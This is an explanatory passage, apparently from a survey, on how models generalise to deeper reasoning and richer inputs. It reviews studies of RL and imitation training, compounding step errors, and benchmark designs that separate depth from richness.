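Secret training data is as much of a problem for tests of reasoning depth as for tests of rich scenes. The clearest experiments therefore use problems that researchers generated themselves, because they then know how many steps the training solutions took. An early example is *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), in which Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to solve small mazes. The networks could then solve larger mazes if they ran for more iterations.

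Extra iterations suit this task because a longer route takes more dependent steps to trace. But the mazes also grew, and doubling the side of a square maze gives it four times as many cells, with more walls and dead ends to represent. The test therefore made the inputs richer as well as the reasoning longer. A purer test of longer reasoning would keep the grid the same size and lengthen the route by making it wind more.

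### Training on up to ten operations, testing on up to twenty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a 100-million-parameter transformer from scratch on arithmetic word problems. They generated the problems with GSM-Infinite, a program that builds a graph of quantities and their dependencies, then turns it into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. One problem describes how the numbers of different kinds of school in three cities are related and asks how many public high schools one city has.

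The pre-training problems took 2 to 10 operations. The test problems fell into three groups, with 2 to 10, 11 to 14, and 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call the number of operations reasoning depth, but a 15-operation problem can have a shorter chain of dependent steps than a 10-operation one. Problems with more operations also tend to include more quantities, which makes the input richer.

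The paper reports two main scores. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is right, which is ordinary accuracy. *Pass@128* is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@128} = 1 - (1-q)^{128}$$

With $q = 1\%$, pass@128 is already 72%. Raising $q$ from 50% to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but leaves pass@128 at practically 100%. If training raises only pass@1, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, whereas a higher pass@128 suggests that the model can solve new ones. But pass@128 can also rise on problems the model could already solve on rare attempts. Raising $q$ from 0.01% to 5% takes pass@128 from about 1% to nearly 100%, although the model could already find the solution once in 10,000 attempts.

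After pre-training, the model solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then applied a form of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They ran it separately on four sets of about 200,000 problems. One set stayed within the pre-training range, and the others had 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20 operations.

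On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On the harder problems, RL with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. With the easiest and hardest training sets, rewards soon stopped rising. A model that nearly always succeeds has little left to learn, and when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

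Once the model has been trained with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, testing it in that range no longer involves a distribution shift. Problems with 15 to 20 operations are still longer than any in training, so the gains on them are the paper's best evidence that a model can learn to go beyond its training range. These problems need at most six more operations than the longest training problems, so the gains don't show whether the model could solve problems with 50.

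The gain from RL depended on the training that came before it. The gain was largest when about a fifth of the pre-training problems came from the top of the 2-to-10 range. In that case, pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the model scored higher before RL but gained less. Zhang and colleagues also tried using part of the compute for further ordinary training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before starting RL. In their main comparison, this beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, though with more compute RL alone reached the highest pass@128.

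An attempt counted as correct only if both the working and the answer were right. The model wrote its solutions as a series of definitions, one for each quantity. A program extracted each quantity's value and the quantities used to calculate it, then compared them with the graph behind the problem. Every quantity in the graph had to appear with the right value and dependencies, but extra steps did not affect the result.

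This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it also rejects valid solutions that use different steps. It would reject the six-operation calculation of Tina's pay if the graph followed the eight-operation reference solution. Longer problems have more places where a valid solution can differ from the graph, so the rule may exaggerate how fast accuracy falls. The effect is probably small here, because all the model's pre-training solutions followed the graph. Basing the reward on the intermediate steps as well as the answer improved pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by another 4–5%.

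### Chains of text transformations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. In their problems, the model has to apply a series of transformations to a short string of letters and write the string after each one. One transformation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

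Most of their models were small networks trained from scratch, but they also fine-tuned two existing language models. The table shows how often these two gave exactly the right output after fine-tuning only on two-step problems.

| Steps in the test problem | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 0% | 0.26% |

The models failed on one-step problems as well as three-step ones, so they had evidently learned to produce solutions of a fixed length. A limit on reasoning depth would not explain the one-step failures, because one-step problems are easier than two-step ones. Similarly, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and added or dropped letters to make their working as long as it had been in training.

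The training data did little to favor a more general rule. If every problem has exactly two transformations, "apply each transformation listed" and "write two steps" fit the data equally well. The models also failed on new combinations of transformations. After training on three of the four possible ordered pairs, they got only 0.01% of problems with the fourth pair right. They generally learned the missing kind of problem quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

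Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. With high probability, the test error $R_{test}$ satisfies

$$R_{test} \le \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\hat{R}_{train}$ is the error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same event. In a strict depth shift, the event "this problem takes three steps" has probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, so $\Delta = 1$ and the bound is at least $2B$. The error cannot exceed $B$, so the bound holds whether the model fails every test problem or solves them all, and evidence for the pessimistic conclusion has to come from the experiments.

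### Learning to compose functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a similar task and found that a model could solve problems that needed more steps than its training problems. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, what each function does. Then they trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on compositions, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. The functions in the test had not appeared in this second stage of training.

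One method was *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model generates solutions, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to reproduce the rest. The other was RL with a reward for the right final answer.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
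| RL on two functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. On five-function problems, a version trained on a mix of one- and two-function problems was 4 percentage points ahead of the starting model with a single attempt, and about 25 points ahead when each had 1,024 attempts. If RL had only made common solutions more common, the gap would have narrowed with more attempts, as it did on problems with one or two functions.

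Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to the three-function problems. The starting model and the two less successful versions ignored the composition in more than half of their responses, for instance by working through only one function. The model trained with RL on two functions never made this error. In 55% of its responses, it handled the composition correctly but made a mistake inside one of the functions.

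The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers, and RL on string compositions raised this to 35%. The same RL did not help a model that lacked those basics. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with story settings. RL on problems about schools failed when pre-training contained almost none of them, but it worked even on 20-operation problems when 1% of the pre-training data consisted of two-operation school problems.

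### Why the conclusions differ

The results of Zhao and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce two-step solutions, and it failed on problems that needed three steps. When Yuan and colleagues trained a similar model to reproduce two-function solutions, it rarely solved problems that needed more than two functions either. Only RL made a large difference. Training a model to reproduce solutions rewards it for matching their wording and length, while RL rewarded any route to the right answer. This may explain why RL taught a more general method.

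Without RL, models can sometimes solve problems that need slightly more steps than their training problems did, if the training problems vary in length. Zhang and colleagues' model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations after ordinary pre-training on problems with 2 to 10. Its training data included nine different operation counts, which is evidence that the length of a solution depends on the problem. Zhao and colleagues' training data contained no such evidence when every problem took two steps.

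The scoring also differs. Zhao and colleagues report how often a single response is exactly right, whereas Zhang and colleagues base their main claim on how often at least one of 128 attempts is right. The same model could score 1% by the first measure and 72% by the second.

Other studies mostly agree that practice on single steps is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, RL on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that needed both. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on composed tasks transfers back to the individual skills, but Zhao and colleagues' models, which learned two-step solutions by imitation, could not do even one step.

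*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to RL on chains of algebra problems, where each problem uses the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began RL with two functions, where their model sometimes succeeded. A model that has never linked two problems will almost never complete a chain of three to five, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. This is probably also why Zhang and colleagues' model learned little from problems with 17 to 20 operations.

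Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested RL in another setting with known training data. They pre-trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first, then levelled off.

Composed training also helps larger models and works on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second could not be solved without the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%. Both models had already trained on large amounts of other text, which may have contained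 solutions just as long, so these results don't confirm that the three-problem chains were a depth shift.

The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, where the expressions $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ and $((a+b)\times c)-d$ both take three operations. The first has a depth of two, because neither bracket depends on the other, and the second has a depth of three. Models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones.

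Models still had more trouble with expressions that are heavier on the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$, than with others of the same depth, so depth does not explain everything either. This may be because a model writing this expression from left to right starts with the number that the calculation uses last.

### When small errors add up

Even a model that has learned a fully general method is less accurate on longer problems if each step carries some risk of error. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting all $t$ steps right is then $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets all the steps right about 90% of the time on a 10-step problem, 82% on a 20-step problem, and 37% on a 100-step problem.

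A decline in accuracy with depth therefore shows that a model has failed to generalise only if accuracy falls faster than $p^t$. Zhao and colleagues' results clearly meet this condition, because a model that solves every two-step problem should solve nearly every three-step one.

Yuan and colleagues' results also fall below the curve. An accuracy of 64% with two functions implies 80% per function, which would give 51% with three and 41% with four. The actual figures were 27% and about 15%. But the later steps may be harder, because some functions make the string longer. One of them puts double brackets around every character, turning each one into five, so applying it twice turns ten letters into 250 characters. The model then has to keep track of more characters at every later step.

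*Debugging code world models* (2026) supports this explanation. The study used Yuan and colleagues' string functions to test models that predict what a program will do when it runs. On the functions the researchers kept, accuracy for a single call averaged 95.3%. If single-call errors simply compounded, accuracy would be 91% for two nested functions and 79% for five, but it was 75% and 25%. With numbers, lists and other kinds of data, the models got every five-function problem right. Since the number of steps was the same, most of the difficulty came from the strings.

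Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a whole-task success rate of $s = 50\%$, a model that is 90% accurate per step can complete tasks of about 7 steps, one that is 99% accurate about 69, and one that is 99.9% accurate about 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely raises scores on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

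Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They wanted to separate *execution*, which means carrying out known steps, from *planning*, which means choosing them, partly because of a dispute over why models fail at long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which requires no planning. The task tests long execution more than depth in the strict sense, since a solver with the whole list of numbers could add pairs of them in parallel.

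Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without writing any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give the same result, but the model's accuracy started well above that. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

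To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the way it began. Using a larger model did not remove it.

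Self-conditioning cannot explain why faultless runs become rare, however. The chance of a faultless run is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_t$$

where $p_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$ when every earlier step was right. Until a run contains its first mistake, there is no mistake for the model to imitate. The drop in accuracy after a correct history does reduce this product. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first mistake, when a person might recover but these models tend to make more.

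Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show self-conditioning and could execute many more steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors were independent from step to step, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.84% and 99.97% per step. These models are from 2025, so current models have different limits.

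### Erratic and systematic errors

Two models can have the same accuracy on long problems but fail in different ways. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of its average answer, and *variance* is how far individual answers scatter around that average. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

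$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks the right option 15 times and a single wrong option 15 times, the squared-error version of the measure gives 0.5. The model is more accurate in the second case, so higher error-incoherence does not necessarily mean worse performance.

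Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and software repairs, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions.

Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were much more erratic, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. Required depth cannot explain the difference, because both groups answered the same questions. The comparison also doesn't prove that writing more causes erratic errors, since a model may write more when it is already confused. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and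 error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

One of their experiments does control the number of steps. They trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards a function's minimum. Each model then had to continue from its own earlier predictions. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they got better at heading for the right point sooner than they became consistent at reaching it.

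Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the errors became less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Repeated attempts can reduce erratic errors but not systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged $E$ answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias did not change. Averaging is practical for a mathematics question, but less so for an agent whose actions cannot be undone. It would also have done little for Zhao and colleagues' models, which tended to copy the nearest pattern from their training. They kept failing this way on new combinations of transformations across a wide range of settings for output randomness.

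## Experiments that vary richness and depth separately

Longer solutions often involve more material. For example, some of Yuan and colleagues' functions lengthened the string. Samiei and colleagues treat such cases as typical. They describe richness and depth as "each shaping and amplifying the other", and conclude that a system must solve both problems together to reason robustly.

This combines two claims. The first, about problems, is that rich inputs and long solutions tend to occur together. The second, about solvers, is that extra richness does more damage when the reasoning is long. If every rich problem in a test is also deep, nobody can tell which of the two caused a failure or whether one made the other worse. A *crossed design* can separate their effects because it tests every combination of the levels of two factors.

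### Whether richness and depth have to rise together

A richer input needs more steps when the question concerns everything in it. Finding the smallest of three objects takes two comparisons, and finding the smallest of thirty takes 29. A solver that compares pairs in parallel needs two rounds for three objects and five for thirty, so the depth rises much more slowly than the number of comparisons. When the question concerns one object that stands out, extra objects may add no steps. In the visual search experiments, GPT-5.5 used hardly any more reasoning tokens to find a uniquely coloured letter among 32 than among four.

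A deeper problem needs a longer input when each step uses a new fact, as in most word problems, but not when the steps reuse the same material. Suppose a picture contains six tangled curves, and the solver must say which of two dots is on the same curve as a star. Moving both dots further from the star makes the solver trace a longer stretch, but the number of curves, crossings and dots stays the same.

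The formal definitions of Samiei and colleagues also separate richness from depth. $K(y \mid x)$ is the length of a program that is given the input $x$. This length does not include $x$, so a longer description of the input does not in itself raise it.

Depth sets a minimum for richness, because an arrow path that never revisits an object needs one more object than it has hops. A crossed design therefore has to use levels of richness that all meet the minimum for its longest path, such as 10 and 40 objects for paths of two and eight hops.

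The designer also has to decide whether to hold the total number of objects or the number of distractors constant, since both can't stay fixed as paths get longer if every hop visits a new object. With ten objects, a two-hop question involves three and leaves seven distractors, while an eight-hop question involves nine and leaves one. Keeping seven distractors in the eight-hop question would require sixteen objects.

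### Reading a two-by-two table

The figures below are invented. They show how often a model might answer correctly in a crossed version of the arrow task.

| Invented accuracy | Two hops | Eight hops |
|---|---|---|
| **10 objects** | 98% | 80% |
| **40 objects** | 90% | 60% |

The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other. Going from 10 to 40 objects lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points at two hops and by 20 at eight, so the main effect of richness is a loss of 14 points. Going from two hops to eight lowers accuracy by 18 points with 10 objects and by 30 with 40, so the main effect of depth is a loss of 24 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of richness, 20 − 8 = 12 points. Extra objects lower accuracy more on long paths, as the claim about amplification predicts.

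That conclusion reverses on another common scale. The *odds* of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, and the *log-odds* are their logarithm:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With ten objects, the odds of a correct answer are 49 to 1 at two hops and 4 to 1 at eight. With 40 objects, they are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The extra objects divide the odds by 5.4 on short paths but only by 2.7 on long ones, so on a log-odds scale, richness has a smaller effect when the reasoning is long. Log-odds stretch out the differences near 100% that percentages compress, such as a fall from 98% to 90%, which means five times as many errors.

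Neither scale is correct in general, so it helps to work out what a particular explanation predicts. If the model reads the picture once and the extra objects make it misread more often, they should multiply accuracy by 90/98 at eight hops, as they do at two, lowering it from 80% to about 73%. If the model instead has to look at the picture again for every hop, eight hops incur the two-hop loss four times, which gives $80\% \times (90/98)^4$, or about 57%, close to the invented 60%. Repeated reading errors could therefore produce the whole interaction, even if the model reasons just as well about crowded pictures as about sparse ones.

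Some interactions don't depend on the scale used to measure performance. If one model scores higher than another on sparse pictures but lower on crowded ones, any rescaling that preserves the order of scores also preserves the reversal.

Interactions also take more data to measure than main effects. With 200 questions in each cell, the standard error of the interaction in the table is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for each main effect. A 95% interval for the 12-point interaction would run from about 2 to 22 points.

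### Arithmetic problems with added distractors

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to a crossed design for language models. Its generator sets the number of operations and the amount of irrelevant text separately. Zhang and colleagues later used the same generator to control the number of operations in training.

The generator starts with a random computation graph, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. It picks one quantity as the query and orders the quantities so that a solver can calculate each from earlier ones. It keeps the problem only if the number of operations matches the target. Then it adds distractors, which are new quantities that depend on the original ones. None of the original quantities depend on the distractors, so the distractors can't affect the answer. Finally, templates turn the whole graph into a story.

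In one of the paper's examples, Bundle Ranch has three adult eagles and twice as many adult owls, and the question asks for its total number of adult animals. The answer is 3 + 6 = 9. Two other statements are about Hamilton Farm, which has four times as many owls as Bundle Ranch, and as many eagles as Bundle Ranch's total minus its eagles. A solver can ignore both statements, but the problem doesn't say that the total is the eagles plus the owls, so the solver has to know that already.

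The paper labels this example as having five operations, although the answer takes one multiplication and one addition. The label makes sense if assigning a value to each of the three relevant quantities also counts as an operation. Either way, five is the number of operations, not the depth.

Distractors of this kind are hard to filter out because they mention the same animals and places as the relevant statements. Zhou and colleagues showed this with retrieval systems, which select the passages that seem relevant and pass only those to a language model. On an older benchmark with ordinary filler, one such system scored 98% on texts of about 8,000 tokens while retrieving only about 2,000 at a time, compared with 100% for Llama 3.1 70B given the whole text. On the new problems, the same model did far better with the whole text than with either of two retrieval systems.

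Each model's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against number of operations, from two operations to the point where accuracy drops below 5%. A model that solved every problem with up to 28 operations and none with more would score about 2,800. The table averages scores over three sets of problems, one of which uses bare variable names instead of stories.

| Model | No distractors | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
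|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |

Zhou and colleagues tested ten models both without distractors and at 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first without distractors but seventh at 32,000 tokens, where it kept about 9% of its original score, compared with 29% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for Qwen2.5-72B. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but a drop this large shows that a ranking on short problems may not hold when the same problems appear in a long text.

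The reversal is an interaction between distractors and models, not between distractors and operations. The area score cannot measure the latter because it adds up accuracy over all the operation counts. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy without distractors follows an S-shaped curve closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 on one set of problems. For the usual S-curve, the log-odds of a correct answer fall in a straight line as the number of operations $n$ rises:

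$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \alpha - \beta n$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, $\alpha$ sets the starting level and $\beta$ is the amount each operation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer. If distractors lower $\alpha$ alone, the whole curve moves to the left, and distractors and operations don't interact on the log-odds scale. If they raise $\beta$, each operation lowers the log-odds more in a longer text. With $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, accuracy reaches 50% at 30 operations. Halving $\alpha$ moves that point to 15 operations, and so does doubling $\beta$. The area under the curve is also almost the same in both cases, so the score can't distinguish them.

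The paper has an example of a curve that moves without changing shape. Some problems run in "reverse", for instance by stating the total and asking for one of its parts. Mistral Large did worse on these, and its curve was essentially the ordinary one shifted to the left. The gap between the two kinds of problem is constant in log-odds, but in percentages it is small for easy problems, large in the middle and small again where the model fails at both. For distractors, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy falls more sharply with the number of operations when the text is longer, which fits the claim about amplification, but they didn't test whether this interaction remains on the log-odds scale.

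They also point out a limitation of the generator, which uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It can make a problem harder only by adding quantities, so its difficult problems are much longer than those in ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Without distractors, more operations always mean a longer text. When the text is fixed at 8,000 tokens, more operations leave slightly less room for distractors.

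The generator keeps the quantities in relevant statements positive and below 1,000, but it doesn't check those in the distractors. Zhou and colleagues noticed that odd values sometimes confused the models, so part of the harm from the distractors may come from strange numbers rather than the amount of text.

### Entities and hops in questions about pictures

Super-CLEVR (2022) was an early attempt to vary several kinds of difficulty independently in questions about pictures. Its tests of visual complexity and redundant wording, neither of which is a form of depth, changed one factor at a time, so they can show the effect of each factor alone but not how the factors interact.

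*M³-VQA* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) reports results by both number of entities and number of hops. An entity is a specific thing, such as a landmark, car model or cat breed, that appears in the picture or the question. A hop is a Wikipedia page that the solver needs. In some questions the hops form a chain. For example, the solver has to identify a stadium, find out which sport it is for, and then find out where that sport began. In others the hops are parallel, as when a question asks which country several cat breeds mostly come from.

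With $V$ entities in the picture, $T$ in the question, and a longest chain of $S$ dependent sub-questions, the number of hops is

$$\text{hops} = V + T + S - 1$$

In 11,225 of the 13,125 questions, $S = 1$, so the number of hops equals the number of entities. The other 1,900 are each about a single entity in the picture. The questions with four or more hops are the same ones that have four or more entities, so their results are identical. Ma and colleagues find that accuracy falls with both hops and entities once models have the relevant evidence, but these are mostly the same trend.

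It is still possible to separate the two. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model without outside information, accuracy was 29.5% on the 3,181 two-hop questions and 35.5% on the 2,183 two-entity questions, which are all two-hop questions as well. The remaining 998 two-hop questions are chains, and their accuracy must have been

$$\frac{29.5 \times 3{,}181 - 35.5 \times 2{,}183}{998} \approx 16\%$$

The same calculation fills in the rest of the table. The number of questions is in brackets.

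| Entities | No chain | Chain of two | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 48% (1,092) | 16% (998) | 26% (902) |
| **2** | 36% (2,183) | None | None |
| **3** | 36% (3,644) | None | None |
| **4 or more** | 29% (4,306) | None | None |

Turning a single question into a chain of two lowered scores by about 31 percentage points, while adding a second entity lowered them by about 12. The questions also differ in other ways, so these drops don't establish that depth matters more than the number of entities. Ma and colleagues generated the parallel questions from templates and a database, and the chains with a language model that wrote follow-up questions. Models also did better on three-step chains than on two-step ones, which depth alone can't explain. Half the table is empty, so we can't tell from the data whether extra entities make a chain harder.

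Another experiment suggests that the chains were hard mainly because of the facts they required. Without evidence, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 26% on three-step chains and 29% on parallel questions with four entities. Given a sentence of evidence for every step, it scored about 60% on the chains and 45% on the parallel questions. Once the facts were available, following a chain was easier for the model than combining four separate results.

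Sung, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found in *CRIT* that the number of hops mattered less than finding the right information. Their questions require both pictures and accompanying text. In one, the solver must name the colour of the object that symbolises what a student called Elara Myles studies. According to the text, Myles studies digital autonomy, and a laptop in one of the pictures symbolises it. The solver has to connect these two statements, find the laptop in the right picture and see that it is silver.

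Accuracy did not fall steadily between two and five hops, and for several models it was highest at five. Sung and colleagues explain that the additional hops usually involve text, which the models handle well, while the visual part of the question stays about as hard. In 55% of the 75 wrong GPT-4o answers they examined, the model looked in the wrong picture, paragraph or type of source. Misreading a picture was the next most common error, about four times as frequent as misunderstanding the text. Faulty reasoning from the right information was the rarest.

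Part of the pattern arises simply because some sources of questions are harder than others. GPT-4o correctly answered 35% of the questions about photographs, 32% of those about video frames and 8% of those about scientific papers, and none of the five-hop questions come from papers. The table compares the actual accuracy at each number of hops with the accuracy expected if only the mix of sources mattered.

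| Hops | Share from papers | GPT-4o, expected | GPT-4o, actual | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, expected | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 32% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 21% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 30.1% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 0% | 34.4% | 32.5% | 36.2% | 44.4% |

For GPT-4o, the mix of sources explains nearly all the variation in accuracy, and the number of hops has no clear separate effect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did 8 points better than expected on the five-hop questions, but with only 151 questions, much of that could be chance. Correcting for the source mix supports Sung and colleagues' conclusion that the number of hops mattered little here, though it removes the puzzle of why accuracy rose at five hops.

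The poor results on papers may not be an effect of richness, because questions about papers differ from questions about photographs in both the amount of material and the kind of image. A question about a paper comes with an average of 7.7 images and about 5,300 tokens of text, compared with 4.4 images and 2,900 tokens for one about photographs, and its images are tables and charts instead of everyday scenes. The video questions have more images than the photograph questions but much less text, and GPT-4o did about equally well on both.

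### Chains and stars

Two questions with the same number of hops can also differ in how the hops connect. *SATURN* (Kamali, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with rendered scenes of six to twelve vehicles and animals. A model had to draw a box around an object described by its position relative to others. In a chain, each relation leads to the next object, as in "the car behind the bus to the left of the horse". In a star, several relations share one object, as in "the car behind the bus, left of the horse and in front of the truck". Hybrid questions combine the two.

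Between zero and six hops, accuracy fell from 74% to 29% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 80% to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose at five hops, however, because all the five-hop questions were chains, while all the six-hop questions were hybrids. Since shape varied along with the number of hops, Kamali and colleagues also looked at each shape separately. Accuracy stayed fairly stable as chains grew longer, but the vision-language models did worse as stars grew.

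A limit on reasoning depth would produce the opposite result. A longer chain has more dependent steps, whereas a solver can check all the relations in a star at once and then combine the results. Stars seem to be difficult because the solver must satisfy many conditions together. Pooling the shapes in a graph of accuracy against "hops" would therefore make a decline look like an effect of depth when it came at least partly from something else.

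The hops also varied in difficulty. "Left of the truck" can mean left as the camera sees it or left from the truck's point of view. Qwen3.5-35B scored 62% when every relation used a single camera's viewpoint and 33% when the relations used the viewpoints of objects. If a benchmark's longer questions also included more changes of viewpoint, it would exaggerate the effect of length.

Kamali and colleagues varied the number of images separately and found no consistent effect on their own system, which scored between 76% and 93%. But extra images only partly test richness, because they mostly show the same objects from other angles. They add pixels and viewpoints but few new objects, and they may reveal details that a single view hides.

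The design of that system, called SATURN, allows a different way to separate perception from reasoning. One part estimates where every object is in three dimensions and which way it faces. A language model then writes a short program that combines spatial relations to find the answer. Because the parts are separate, the researchers could replace the estimated positions with the true ones and leave the reasoning procedure unchanged. Overall accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, which eliminated about three quarters of the errors. Most vision-language models don't allow this substitution, because one network handles both perception and reasoning. For those models, separating the two depends on choosing the questions carefully.

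## What a fall in accuracy on each kind of shift shows

Even a test that changes only richness or only depth leaves its result open to interpretation. Suppose accuracy falls once the problems go beyond the training maximum. The usual conclusion is that the system has not learned the general procedure, such as keeping each object's features separate or following each arrow in turn. That conclusion needs four premises:

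- The test problems are richer or deeper than any in training.
- Every problem has a right answer that the system is able to give, and the scoring accepts it.
- Nothing else that grows with richness or depth lowered accuracy.
- A system that had learned the general procedure would have stayed accurate.

### Rival explanations and controls

Each premise can fail, and an experimenter can usually check whether it has.

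| Premise | Rival explanation | Control for a richness shift | Control for a depth shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test goes beyond training | Training included similar cases | Generate the training pictures and record their object counts | Generate the training problems and record their depth |
| The right answer is available | Ambiguous or unsolvable items | State what counts as an object | Run a solver on every problem |
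| The right answer is available | Output limits | Ask about one object instead of all of them | Ask for the result instead of every step |
| Nothing else lowers accuracy | Misread inputs | Keep each object the same size in pixels | Use the same input at every depth |
| Nothing else lowers accuracy | Memory load | Let the system look at the picture again | Show the current state after each step |
| A general procedure stays accurate | Compounding slips | Compare with accuracy on single objects | Compare with accuracy on single steps |

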